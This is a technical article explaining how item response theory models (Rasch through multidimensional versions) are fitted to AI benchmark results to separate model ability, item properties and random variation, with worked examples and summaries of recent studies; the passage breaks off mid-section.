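# Item-response models for AI benchmarks: separating ability, item bias and random variation

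## Benchmark results and the basic item-response model

Item response theory is a branch of statistics that explains each answer on a test by the test-taker's ability and the question's properties. Psychologists and educational testers developed it for testing people. AI researchers now apply it to benchmarks, the sets of questions or tasks they use to compare language models. Here the language model is the test-taker, each question together with its scoring rule is an item, and the data record which models got which items right.

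The theory grew out of work on educational tests in the 1950s and 1960s. Georg Rasch, a Danish mathematician, published its simplest formula in 1960. Truong and Koyejo (2025), in *AI Measurement Science*, point out that the formula had already appeared elsewhere, and that Rasch's own contribution was the requirement that an analyst be able to separate the person's effect on the results from the question's. Testing bodies later used the theory for the SAT, the GRE and the TOEFL.

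Item response theory reached machine learning around 2016. *Making Sense of Item Response Theory in Machine Learning* (Martínez-Plumed, Prudêncio and colleagues, 2016) treated classifiers as the examinees and the cases they had to classify as the items. Lalor, Wu and Yu (2016), in *Building an Evaluation Scale using Item Response Theory*, applied the method to language processing. They gave crowd workers 180 pairs of sentences, with about a thousand workers for each batch of 90, and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. They kept the 124 pairs that survived inspection and fitted the theory, then placed a neural network on the scale built from the human answers. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2018) applied the theory to programs that play video games. In current work, the respondents are usually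 all language models. For example, Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, collected the answers of 114 models to 20,986 items.

### Three models, four items

Item-response models start from a response matrix, a table with one row per language model and one column per item. A 1 marks a correct answer and a 0 marks a wrong one. This invented example is small enough to check by hand.

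| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 75% |
| Model B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Model C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% |

A leaderboard would show only the last column, so B and C would tie. But C failed item 2, which both others solved, and solved item 4, which both others failed. C may have guessed the answer to item 4, may have been trained on it, or may be unusually strong on its topic. The official answer may also be wrong, with C making the same mistake. C's 50% score does not distinguish between these explanations. Averaging also hides differences between the items. Item 1 cannot separate these models, and item 2 looks easier than items 3 and 4.

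Published scores have the same ambiguity. GPT-4o scored 85.7% on MedQA, a set of medical questions, and Zhuang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ask whether the missing 14.3% comes from the model's limits, momentary lapses or bad items. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about MMLU, a broad multiple-choice benchmark on which average accuracy has kept rising. Without the answers to individual items, nobody can tell whether that rise comes from real improvement or from questions that have become too easy or leaked into training data.

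Real matrices also have missing entries. *Data*, a chapter of a Stanford textbook on AI measurement, gives the example of LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems that grows over time. Its table of 72 models by 1,055 problems is only 88.8% full, because older models were tested only on the earlier problems. Two models' accuracies may therefore be based on different sets of problems. An item-response model can be fitted to the filled cells alone, provided that enough shared items link the models. However, the missing entries are not random, because the newer models, which tend to be stronger, have complete rows.

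### From one parameter to four

The Rasch or one-parameter version gives each language model m an ability θ and each item i a difficulty b. The probability that the model solves the item depends only on the gap between them:

P = σ(θ − b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. When θ equals b, P is one half. A model whose ability is one unit above the item's difficulty succeeds with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−1)) = 0.73. The probability is 0.88 at two units above and 0.27 at one unit below.

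Ability and difficulty are measured in logits. The odds of success are P / (1 − P), and the logit is their natural logarithm. Taking the logit of the Rasch formula inverts σ and gives logit(P) = θ − b. One more logit of ability therefore multiplies the odds by e, about 2.72, on any item. For example, two models with abilities 1 and 0 have odds of 2.72 and 1 on an item of difficulty 0, and odds of 0.368 and 0.135 on an item of difficulty 2. The ratio is 2.72 in both cases, so the comparison between the models does not depend on the item. Rasch called this property specific objectivity.

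Items differ in more than difficulty, however. Some separate strong models from weak ones sharply and others barely do. The two-parameter version, which Allan Birnbaum published in 1968, multiplies the gap by the item's discrimination a:

P = σ(a(θ − b))

With a = 2, a model one unit above the item succeeds with probability 0.88 instead of 0.73. With a = 0.5, the probability is only 0.62. When two items differ in a, their curves can cross, so which item is harder depends on the model's ability. For example, on a flat item (a = 0.5, b = 0) and a steep one (a = 2, b = 0.5), a model at θ = −1 has a 38% chance on the flat item and 5% on the steep one, while a model at θ = 2 has 73% and 95%. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) points out that, as long as a is positive, the model with the higher θ still has the higher predicted chance on every item.

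A model that knows nothing can still pick the right option out of four about a quarter of the time. The three-parameter version allows for this with a floor c. The four-parameter version, which Barton and Lord introduced in 1981, adds a ceiling d, originally to allow for able people who slip:

P = c + (d − c) σ(a(θ − b))

Setting d = 1 gives the three-parameter model. Also setting c = 0 gives the two-parameter model, and also fixing a = 1 gives the Rasch model. When there is a floor or a ceiling, b marks the ability at which the chance of a correct answer is halfway between c and d, rather than 50%.

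| θ − b | Rasch | a = 2 | a = 2, c = 0.25 | a = 2, c = 0.25, d = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

The floor affects the predicted success rate most for weak models, and the ceiling affects it most for strong ones. With the ceiling, a model whose ability is three units above an item's difficulty still fails one time in twenty instead of almost never. Whether a floor makes sense depends on the task. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo consider it inappropriate for video games, where a random player should score badly, and the same reasoning applies to programming tasks with hidden tests. Land and Bikel note that on multiple-choice items the floor can be lower than one over the number of options when models are drawn to a tempting wrong answer.

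Choosing a version is partly a matter of principle. Rasch's followers, as Truong and Koyejo describe them, keep his formula and discard the items that don't fit it, while other psychometricians add parameters until the formula matches the data. Versions with more parameters tend to fit language-model data better. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) reports that fit improved with each added parameter on most of the benchmark slices it examined. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, compared two of the versions on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from software projects. The two-parameter version fitted better than Rasch even after a penalty for its extra parameters, but the two versions' ability estimates correlated at .995, so the choice hardly mattered for ranking systems on that benchmark.

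### What the formulas take for granted

All four versions give each language model a single number θ, so they assume that every item measures the same ability. This assumption can fail even when the items look alike. Lalor and colleagues found that their sentence pairs measured three separate abilities, one for each label, and had to analyse the three groups separately. They dropped one group of harder items because they found no usable solution for it.

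The formulas also assume that answers are independent once ability is known. If a model has a 70% chance of solving each of two items, it should solve both 49% of the time. But suppose both items depend on the same passage, and a model solves both if it understands the passage and neither if it doesn't. Then it solves both 70% of the time, and the pair provides only as much evidence as one item. A fit that counts them as two will underestimate the uncertainty in θ.

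The item-response model also assumes that test-takers answer independently of one another, which is doubtful for language models that share training data or derive from the same parent model. Land and Bikel limited this problem by choosing their 114 models so that the right and wrong answers of any two correlated below 0.8.

Finally, an item has the same a, b, c and d for every language model. The formulas cannot represent an item that is easier for one model because of its training data, or harder in Finnish than in English. Interactive tasks also strain this assumption. According to *Data*, the difficulty of the next step in a web-browsing task depends on what the model has already done, so different models do not face quite the same item.

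### Why the scale needs a convention

Adding 10 to every ability θ and every difficulty b leaves each gap θ − b, and therefore every probability, unchanged. The location of the scale is therefore not identified, meaning that even unlimited data could not determine it. In models with a discrimination parameter a, the unit of the scale is not identified either, because doubling every θ and every b while halving every a leaves a(θ − b) unchanged. The Rasch model holds a at 1, so stretching the scale would change its predictions, and only the location remains unidentified.

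Analysts set the scale's zero point by convention. They may make the abilities sum to zero, fix one item's difficulty at zero, or use a prior centred on zero. If the discrimination parameter is free, they also need to fix the unit, usually by giving the abilities a standard deviation of 1. Land and Bikel fix both with a penalty that grows as the mean of θ moves away from 0 or its standard deviation moves away from 1.

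By convention, an ability (θ) of 0 usually means the average for the models in the table. If someone adds ten strong models and refits the table, every older model's θ drops, though none of those models has changed. Shifting the zero point doesn't change the differences between abilities, but outside the Rasch formula those differences still depend on the chosen unit.

### Finding the parameters

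Maximum likelihood estimation searches for the parameter values that make the observed table as probable as possible. Given independence, the probability of the table is a product with one factor per cell, which is P where the model was right and 1 − P where it was wrong. A computer maximizes the logarithm of that product in steps. For the Rasch formula, the slope with respect to one model's θ is the sum, over items, of the observed answer (1 if right, 0 if wrong) minus P. So θ goes up while the model has more right answers than predicted from the current values, and settles when the predicted total equals the actual one. An item's difficulty goes up while the item has fewer right answers than predicted, and settles when its totals match.

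For the invented table, with the abilities averaging zero, this gives θ = 1.04 for A and −0.52 for both B and C. Item 2 gets b = −0.80, and items 3 and 4 each get 0.77. B and C tie because the Rasch fit uses only how many items each model solved. According to the fit, C had a 57% chance of solving item 2, which it failed, and a 22% chance of solving item 4, which it solved. With one trial per cell, we can't tell from the table whether those two results were luck or reflect something lasting about C. Item 1 has no finite estimate because every model solved it, so the likelihood keeps rising as b falls towards minus infinity. Land and Bikel set aside 1,685 items, 8% of their total, on which every generative model gave the same answer.

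Estimating all abilities and difficulties at once in this way leaves the item estimates slightly biased. Truong and Koyejo explain that adding test-takers to a test of fixed length does not remove the bias, because each one adds a new θ that must be estimated from only a few answers. They consider the bias small for tests of more than about 100 items, and most benchmarks are that long. Benchmarks have a different weakness, which is too few language models per item. The usual remedy for the bias is marginal maximum likelihood, which treats abilities as random draws from a bell curve, averages over them to estimate the items, and only then estimates each θ. Lalor and colleagues used this method.

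Bayesian estimation starts from a prior, a probability distribution for each parameter before the data come in, and multiplies it by the likelihood to get the posterior. If the three abilities are held at the values above and b has a bell-curve prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the most probable difficulty for item 1 is −0.92. This is low because every model solved the item, but it is finite. The figure depends a good deal on the prior, since three correct answers show only that the item is not hard for these models. Except in simple cases, no formula gives the posterior directly, so software either draws thousands of samples from it or finds a simpler distribution close to it. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, used such an approximation to fit the Rasch formula to coding benchmarks. The posterior gives a distribution for each parameter, from which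 an analyst can calculate a range that contains θ with 95% probability.

### When the language model runs inside a scaffold

Many current benchmarks test agents. An agent is a language model inside a scaffold, the program that supplies its tools and prompts and sets how often it can retry. Each row of the response matrix, and the θ estimated from it, then describes the model and scaffold together. A good scaffold can raise a mediocre model's score, and we can't separate the two effects from that row alone.

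Ge and colleagues split the ability into two parts that add up:

P = σ(θ_model + θ_scaffold − b)

Splitting ability into θ_model and θ_scaffold lets an analyst join leaderboards together and predict how an untried combination will perform, because two leaderboards often share language models and scaffolds even though they seldom share the same combination. The split also brings back the problem of the shifting scale. If a language model and a scaffold appear only with each other, the data determine only the sum of their terms, since adding a constant to θ_model and subtracting it from θ_scaffold leaves that sum unchanged.

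Bulut analysed 166 runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that 93 of the 111 language models appeared in only one scaffold, counting each undisclosed model as a separate one. Across all the runs, 53% of the variance in ability seemed to come from the language model and 38% from the scaffold, but for most runs this split depended mostly on the prior. Among the 35 runs in which models and scaffolds really cross, the shares were 81% and 14%. These shares are still rough, with an interval of 54% to 93% for the language model's. Estimates were firmer on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks with far more crossing, where the language model accounted for 88% of the variance and the scaffold for 8%.

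Ge and colleagues found that the effects of model and scaffold could simply be added, without a term for the particular pairing. Bulut tested that claim on both benchmarks and rejected it, but the pairing accounted for only 4% to 5% of the variance where models and scaffolds cross. Part of that is probably not interaction, since repeated submissions listing the same model and scaffold also differed by more than measurement error can explain. A language model's ability still seems to carry over reasonably well between scaffolds. On Terminal-Bench, Bulut estimated the abilities of 25 models without using any runs in the benchmark's reference scaffold, and the estimates correlated at .95 with the same models' performance in that scaffold.

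## What an ability estimate means and how it differs from accuracy

In the invented table of three models and four items, B and C each solved two items, though not the same two, and the Rasch fit gave both an ability of −0.52. The tie follows from the formula. Write x = 1 for each item that a language model solves and x = 0 for each item that it fails, and let S be its number of right answers. Given independence, the probability of the model's whole row of answers simplifies to

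P(row) = e^(θS) × e^(−Σxb) / Π(1 + e^(θ − b))

The sum Σ and the product Π run over all the items. Only the factor e^(θS) contains both the ability θ and the answers, and it depends on the answers only through their total, S. The factor e^(−Σxb) depends on which items the model solved, but it does not contain θ, so it does not affect the relative likelihood of different values of θ. Statisticians call S a sufficient statistic for θ because, once we know how many items a model solved, we learn nothing more about its ability from knowing which ones.

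Which items a model solved still helps show whether the formula fits. B solved item 2 (b = −0.80) and C solved item 4 (b = 0.77), so if the two models have the same ability, B's row of answers is e^(0.80 + 0.77) = 4.8 times as probable as C's. This ratio is the same at every value of θ, so it doesn't help estimate their ability.

When every model has answered every item, a Rasch fit ranks the models exactly as accuracy does but spaces them differently. If all the items have difficulty 0, a rise in accuracy from 50% to 51% adds 0.04 logits to the ability estimate θ, while a rise from 98% to 99% adds 0.70. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, another chapter of the textbook on AI measurement, compares ability with temperature in degrees Celsius. Both scales have an arbitrary zero, so a model at θ = 2 is not twice as able as one at θ = 1.

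The converse also holds. *Models* gives a theorem that if success depends only on the gap θ − b, through some rising curve, and the total score is sufficient for θ, then the curve must be logistic, which makes the formula Rasch's. *Models* concludes that reducing a row of answers to its accuracy is justified only if the total is sufficient. Other psychometricians think this requirement is too strict, but their reasons can't be explained without first introducing the two-parameter version.

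### What discrimination does to the score

In the two-parameter version, the same algebra multiplies θ by Σax instead of S. The sufficient statistic is therefore a weighted total in which each right answer counts in proportion to its item's discrimination, a. The invented example below has four items, all with difficulty 0 and known discriminations.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Accuracy | Weighted total | θ |
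|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | | | |
| Model D | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 4 | 0.86 |
| Model E | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 1 | −0.86 |
| Model F | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 75% | 3 | 0.24 |

The estimate of θ is the value at which the predicted weighted total equals the actual one. At θ = 0.86, the formula predicts an 85% chance of solving each steep item and a 61% chance of solving each flat one. The predicted total is then 2 × 0.85 + 2 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.61 + 0.5 × 0.61, or about 4, which matches D's actual total. D and E have the same accuracy, but their ability estimates differ by 1.72. F solved more items than D but has a lower ability estimate.

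All the items were equally hard, so difficulty played no part in this, but the weights would be the same even if difficulty varied. When all models answer the same items, the two-parameter version gives no extra weight to right answers on hard items. The three-parameter version gives them less weight, because a right answer to a very hard multiple-choice item is quite likely to be a guess. With a floor of 0.25 and a = 1, a right answer has a weight of 0.97 if the item lies two units below the model's ability and 0.35 if it lies two units above.

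An item gets a high discrimination when models that succeed on it also tend to succeed on the other items. Suppose a benchmark has 90 mathematics items and 10 law items, and skill at law is loosely related to skill at mathematics. The law items will tend to get low discriminations, so law will count for less in θ than in accuracy, where it has a tenth of the weight. Whether that is a correction or a distortion depends on the benchmark's purpose. The discrimination estimates can also be wrong. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) found item estimates unreliable when the set of models is small.

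### Two definitions of capability

Model F has higher accuracy than model D but a lower ability estimate, so which one is more capable depends on how capability is defined. Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* that evaluators usually choose a definition without noticing. Nearly all published benchmark results follow what psychologists call classical test theory, in which an observed score is a true score plus random error that averages zero. Under this theory, capability is a model's average performance over a defined set or distribution of questions. Item response theory instead defines capability as a latent trait, an unobserved quantity that generates the answers according to a particular formula.

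Anyone can compute average performance without fitting an item-response model, and it doesn't change when other AI models are added to the comparison. If a company wants to know how many of its own support tickets a model can resolve, the average over a fair sample of tickets is the quantity it needs, whatever the estimate of θ. Jo and Wilson consider the view that benchmarks are engineering tools, for which a simple shared number matters more than a precise account of what it measures. They accept such uses but reply that the number still depends on assumptions about which variation is noise, and that those assumptions start to matter once people cite the number as evidence of scientific progress.

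The psychometricians Sijtsma, Ellis and Borsboom (2024) defend the plain total in *Recognize the Value of the Sum Score, Psychometrics’ Greatest Accomplishment*, relying on a theorem that Grayson proved in 1988. The theorem covers the two- and three-parameter models and many looser ones, provided that there is a single ability, that answers are independent given that ability, and that the chance of success never falls as ability rises. Under those conditions, test-takers with a higher total have a higher ability on average. Pairs like D and F can still come out in the wrong order, so the total loses some information outside the Rasch formula, but it remains a sound basis for ranking. Their *Rejoinder to McNeish and Mislevy* distinguishes the latent-variable model from the latent-variable score. A model that fits well can justify using the total without its own score replacing it, and test-takers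 may find weighted scores impossible to understand and unfair. AI developers might well object for the same reasons if estimated discriminations lowered their model's rank on a leaderboard.

The main argument for estimating a latent trait is that average accuracy depends on which items are in the benchmark. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) treats a benchmark as a distribution over difficulty. Under the Rasch formula, a model with θ = 1 has a 73% chance of answering an item of difficulty 0 correctly and a 27% chance on an item of difficulty 2. If a benchmark contains equal numbers of each, the model's expected accuracy is 50%. If four-fifths of the items are the easier kind, it is 64%, although the model is the same. An ability estimate accounts for the mix of difficulties, so researchers can use it to compare models that answered different items, as long as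 the formula holds and enough shared items or models link the data.

Jo and Wilson applied both definitions to seven open models on eight tasks, with several phrasings of each question. The rankings mostly agreed, though the item-response fit separated some models that accuracy could not, using fewer questions. One Qwen model had the same accuracy on a word-category task and a sarcasm task but a higher ability on the word-category task, because its questions were harder. Difficulty affects this comparison because it is between two sets of items rather than two models on one set.

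They do not declare either definition correct, and they advise evaluators to check whether a conclusion holds under both definitions. They also point out a weakness in both, which treat a model's departures from its expected performance as random even though rewording a question can consistently raise or lower a language model's chance of success. Most benchmarks word each question only one way, so evaluators cannot separate the effect of the wording from the model's grasp of the question.

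### How far the rankings differ in practice

In the largest comparison, Li, Tang and colleagues (*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, 2025) fitted the three-parameter version to public leaderboard data for more than 3,000 models on five benchmarks, then ranked the models by ability instead of accuracy. This moved 23% of the models by more than ten places on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 31% on HellaSwag, where models choose the most sensible continuation of a short passage.

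Those percentages make the reordering sound larger than it is, because ten places is only a third of one percent of a list of 3,000. GSM8K's roughly 1,300 items also allow only about 1,300 different totals, so many models must tie on accuracy, and any finer score will reorder them. Accuracy and ability correlated at 0.99 on GSM8K and 0.96 on HellaSwag. The rank correlation was 0.97 on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common falsehoods, but only 0.91 on ARC's science questions and 0.86 on WinoGrande's pronoun puzzles, so the choice of score matters more on those two.

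Ranking models by ability instead of accuracy can change individual positions a lot. Two models with accuracies of 0.713 and 0.714 on ARC ranked 270th and 2,612th by ability. Li and colleagues attribute such cases to the higher-ranked model solving harder items. For a pair with equal accuracy on WinoGrande, they add that the harder items were also more discriminating. Discrimination must account for the higher ability estimate, because a correct answer gets no extra weight for difficulty alone when both models face the same items.

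It is harder to say whether the ability ranking is better. If a single ability determines every model's probability of answering each item correctly, a model with higher θ also has higher expected accuracy, and with enough items both scores must produce the same ranking. Large disagreements on complete data therefore come either from random variation, which good weights reduce, or from items that measure more than one thing. We cannot tell which from the rank shifts alone. Li and colleagues did check how well their formula fit the data, and rated the fit good or acceptable on all five benchmarks.

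ATLAS was designed mainly to shorten tests, and here ability has a clearer advantage over accuracy. The system updates θ after each answer and picks the next item at random from the five that would be most informative at the current estimate. It stops when the standard error of θ falls below a chosen threshold, after at least 30 items. At the strictest threshold, it used an average of 41 of HellaSwag's 5,600 items, and its estimates differed from those based on all the items by 0.157 on average. Accuracy is almost useless for comparing models in such a test, because a strong model gets harder items than a weak one and both might answer about half of theirs correctly.

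Missing data can accidentally cause the same problem. Kang (2026), in *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure*, gives the example of a strong system (θ = 2) tested only on items of difficulty 1 and a weak one (θ = −0.5) tested only on items of difficulty −1.5. Each system's ability is one unit above the difficulty of its items, so with a = 1 both have an expected accuracy of 73%, even though their abilities differ by 2.5.

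Kang simulated four kinds of evaluation in which the true ranking was known and compared it with the rankings from plain averages and from a two-parameter fit. Averages did worst in a simulation of eight security products and six types of attack, where their rank correlation with the truth was 0.809. A third of the combinations were missing, and not at random, as one weak product was tested only against easy attacks and the best product mostly against hard ones. The two-parameter fit recovered the ranking perfectly in this simulation, and its mean correlation was at least 0.996 in all four. In the simulation with complete data, which imitated a language benchmark, both methods had a correlation of 1.000.

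A further sweep varied the share of missing data and the range of difficulty. The averages' correlation fell as low as 0.24 when the missing results favoured some systems over others, 70% of the data was missing and difficulties were spread over five units, but it never fell below 0.77 when data was missing at random. So averages are most distorted when stronger systems tend to take harder tests, a pattern that a leaderboard could easily produce by adding harder problems over time.

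These simulations favour the item-response model, however, because Kang generated the data from the two-parameter formula and then fitted the same formula to them. Kang acknowledges this and does not claim that real evaluations follow the formula. Each simulated system also made at least 100 attempts at every item it faced, whereas most benchmarks record one. The results show how badly averages can fail when data follow the formula, but not how well the fitted model would perform on real benchmarks, where the assumption of a single ability may be false.

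### When one ability is not enough

If each model has a single ability θ and all discriminations are positive, the models rank in the same order on every item. *Models* points out that this fails when one language model beats another at mathematics but loses to it at coding.

Multidimensional item response theory gives each model several abilities. With two, the formula is

P = σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − h)

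Here a₁ and a₂ are the item's discriminations on the two abilities, and h replaces the product ab from the two-parameter formula. A high value on one ability can make up for a low value on the other. On an item with a₁ = a₂ = 1 and h = 1, for example, models with abilities (2, 0) and (0, 2) both have a 73% chance of answering correctly.

The largest recent test of the one-ability assumption is *BenchMIRT* (2026), from the nonprofit research institute Ai2. Ai2 fitted a multidimensional item-response model to the answers of 100 open-weight models on more than 34,000 items from 16 benchmarks. Six of the benchmarks test general reasoning and ten come from a suite of safety tests. The fit used no information about which benchmarks belonged to which group, but it produced two main dimensions, and the same two appeared when Ai2 repeated the analysis from scratch. One followed scores on the reasoning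 benchmarks and the other followed scores on most of the safety benchmarks, so Ai2 named them general reasoning and safety.

This table gives the correlation between models' scores on some of the benchmarks and their positions on the two dimensions.

| Benchmark | What it tests | General reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning | 0.97 | −0.21 |
| HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | 0.32 | −0.90 |
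| XSTest | Refusing harmful requests but not harmless ones | 0.46 | −0.53 |
| BBQ | Avoiding social stereotypes | 0.85 | −0.06 |
| WMDP | Lacking dangerous knowledge | −0.89 | 0.21 |

The direction of a dimension is as arbitrary as the zero point. The safety dimension runs from safe to unsafe, so the minus signs for HarmBench and XSTest in the safety column don't mean that safer models do worse on them.

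BBQ belongs to the safety suite, but its scores track general reasoning and have almost no relation to the safety dimension. One of its questions, about a grandson and a grandfather trying to book an Uber, tests for age bias but also requires a model to keep track of who is who and reason from the evidence given. A low score may therefore reflect poor reading as much as prejudice. However, all 100 models came out by March 2025. Newer models might rarely misread such questions, in which case bias could explain more of the remaining errors.

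WMDP tests for knowledge that could help someone misuse biology, chemistry or computer security. Ai2 scores a model higher for refusing or failing to supply this knowledge, so a model can score well just by lacking it. Models that reason better tend to have more of this knowledge, so they score lower. The score has no significant correlation with the safety dimension.

Single benchmarks also mix different kinds of item. HarmBench's requests for phishing emails measure the safety dimension, but its requests for copyrighted lyrics measure it much less strongly. In WildJailbreak, 250 of the 2,250 prompts are harmless, and these tend to measure general reasoning.

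Ai2 also tested the fit on individual answers it hadn't seen, and it predicted 79% of them correctly. A simpler method, which assumes that a model does about as well on each item as on the benchmark overall, predicted 70% correctly. The improvement shows that item properties help, but it doesn't show that the second ability does, because the simpler method ignores difficulty and an ordinary fit with one ability might close much of the gap.

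The benchmark's average was slightly better than BenchMIRT at ranking models by their performance on randomly held-out items, as Ai2 acknowledges. Randomly chosen items have the same mix of content as the rest of the benchmark, so the average on the remaining items estimates that performance directly. BenchMIRT estimates it indirectly, from estimated abilities and item properties that each have their own error. An evaluator who only wants to know which models will do best on more questions of the same kind has little reason to replace the average. BenchMIRT is more useful for finding out what the questions have in common.

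### Why the dimensions depend on the benchmarks

In these fits, a dimension is a pattern in which some models do better than others across many items. Ai2's collection contains thousands of items on which some models refuse and others comply, and that shared variation produces the safety dimension. Without the safety benchmarks, very little in the data would depend on willingness to refuse, and the dimension would probably disappear. Adding benchmarks in twenty languages might instead produce a dimension for multilingual skill. Ai2 also warns that a different mix of evaluations could bring out different abilities.

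The dimensions found depend just as much on which models are tested. If every model refused the same requests, the safety items could not distinguish them, however many items there were. If models that are good at coding were always equally good at mathematics, one dimension would cover both, even though they are different skills. Finding only two dimensions therefore doesn't mean language models have only two abilities. Safety alone may need several dimensions. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) covers benchmarks for harmful compliance, excessive refusal, contextual harm and truthfulness, and a model could do well at one of these and badly at another.

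Naming the dimensions requires interpretation, because the data alone do not determine which directions to name. With two abilities, an analyst can rotate the axes and adjust the discriminations to match without changing any predicted probability. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) encountered this problem with HarmBench. A single dimension was too weak to explain the answers of the models it examined, but the fit did not show what the extra dimensions represented.

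Analysts can avoid some of this ambiguity by deciding the structure in advance. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) gives each model one general ability and a separate ability for each domain. It shares information across domains, which makes estimates steadier for domains with few items. On data from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by Hugging Face, its measures of capability were more reliable than those from competing methods.

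Cognitive diagnostic models, which Jo and Wilson also describe, list the skills that each item requires. For instance, 3 + 4 − 1 requires addition and subtraction. In one common version, a test-taker with all the required skills succeeds except for an occasional slip, and anyone else can succeed only by guessing. Strength in one skill therefore cannot make up for the lack of another, whereas it can in the formula with a₁ and a₂.

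The results still depend on which skills the analyst lists. Jo and Wilson estimated the social reasoning of their seven models in two ways from the same answers. One structure left out world knowledge, so failures on a film-recommendation task could be explained only by low social reasoning. The other included world knowledge, which explained some of the failures, and the estimates of social reasoning were markedly higher.

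## Telling random variation from model-specific item effects

A fit with several abilities, or with a list of required skills, can explain patterns that run across many items, but it leaves individual surprises unexplained. In the invented table of three models and four items, C failed item 2 and solved item 4, both against the odds given by the Rasch fit. That may have been luck, but it is also possible that C would fail item 2 nearly every time. The formula can represent this with one more term, the model-by-item effect δ, which has its own value for every pair of language model and item:

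logit(p) = θ − b + δ

Here p is the model's success rate on the item, the share of attempts that would succeed if it could be retried endlessly under the same conditions. Each trial is a Bernoulli draw, so it succeeds with probability p regardless of the results of other trials. For C on item 2, θ − b is 0.28. If δ is 0, p is 57% and the failure was bad luck. If δ is −3, p is 6% and C will almost always fail.

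### Four sources of variation

An evaluator has to separate four sources of variation: chance, model-by-item effects, the choice of items, and the choice of prompt or settings.

| Source | What varies | What reduces its effect on an average score |
|---|---|---|
| Chance in a single answer | The result of a fresh attempt at the same item, with the same prompt and settings | More trials or more items |
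| Choice of items | The score on another, equally suitable set of items | More items |
| Choice of prompt or settings | The score with another wording, order of options or number of worked examples | More prompts or settings |
| Model-by-item effects | The items on which a model does better or worse than expected, which stay the same on every repeat | More items |

Grading is another source of variation when people or another language model mark the answers, but the examples here assume a fixed answer key or an automatic test.

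The relative sizes of these sources of variance depend on the benchmark and the study design. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) split up the variance of an average MMLU score. Differences between items accounted for 80%, the interaction of item and language model for 10.5%, the choice of language model for 6.7%, and all the prompt terms together for 2.7%. Chance contributed almost nothing, partly because the design averaged it over more answers than the other terms. On a safety benchmark with three language models as judges, differences between the judges were the largest source of variance, at 43.8%, and their disagreements about particular items added another 16.7%.

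### Why one trial per item is not enough

If each δ is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation s, and the response matrix has one trial per cell, then each δ affects only one right or wrong answer. When δ is unknown, the chance of a right answer is the average of σ(η + δ) over that distribution, where η = θ − b.

That average has no exact formula, but there is a good approximation. The logistic curve σ is close to the cumulative curve of a normal distribution with variance 8/π. Adding an independent normal δ raises the variance to 8/π + s², which stretches the curve sideways without changing its shape much. The result is

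P(right) ≈ σ(η / √(1 + πs²/8))

| η | No model-by-item effects | s = 1 | s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.87 |

With s = 2, the divisor is 1.60, so a gap of 2 logits gives a 78% chance of success, the same as a gap of 1.25 with no model-by-item effects. Now compare a world where s = 2 with one where every δ is zero and every ability and difficulty is divided by 1.60. Each cell has practically the same chance of holding a 1 in both worlds, and the cells are independent in both, so any given table has about the same probability in both. Adding models or items does not help distinguish them, because each new cell brings its own unknown δ.

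For η = 2 and s = 2, the exact probability is 0.775 and the approximate formula gives 0.777. In principle, a very large table might make such small differences in the shape of the curve detectable. But the estimate of s would then depend entirely on the bell curve and the logistic curve being exactly right, and there is little reason to believe they are.

In the two-parameter version, the discrimination a absorbs the change of scale, so items on which δ varies more will appear to have lower discrimination. In *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026) write the scale into the logistic curve as a separate divisor and liken it to temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a language model picks its next word. With one answer per cell, model-by-item effects would flatten the curve just as greater randomness would.

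The same problem arises when answers are scored on a scale rather than marked right or wrong. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) analysed scores from 0 to 5 given by language models acting as judges, and split them into effects of the system, the item, the judge and their combinations. With a single run, the effect of a particular combination of system, item and judge cannot be separated from chance, so Anand ran everything three times. Anand also audited 628 papers and found that fewer than one in four stated whether the evaluation was run more than once.

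### What a second trial adds

Suppose one model solves half the items in a benchmark with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.5, while another solves every item with probability 0.7. With one trial per item, both have an expected accuracy of 70%. With two trials per item, the first model is expected to solve 53% of items both times, the average of 0.81 and 0.25, and the second 49%.

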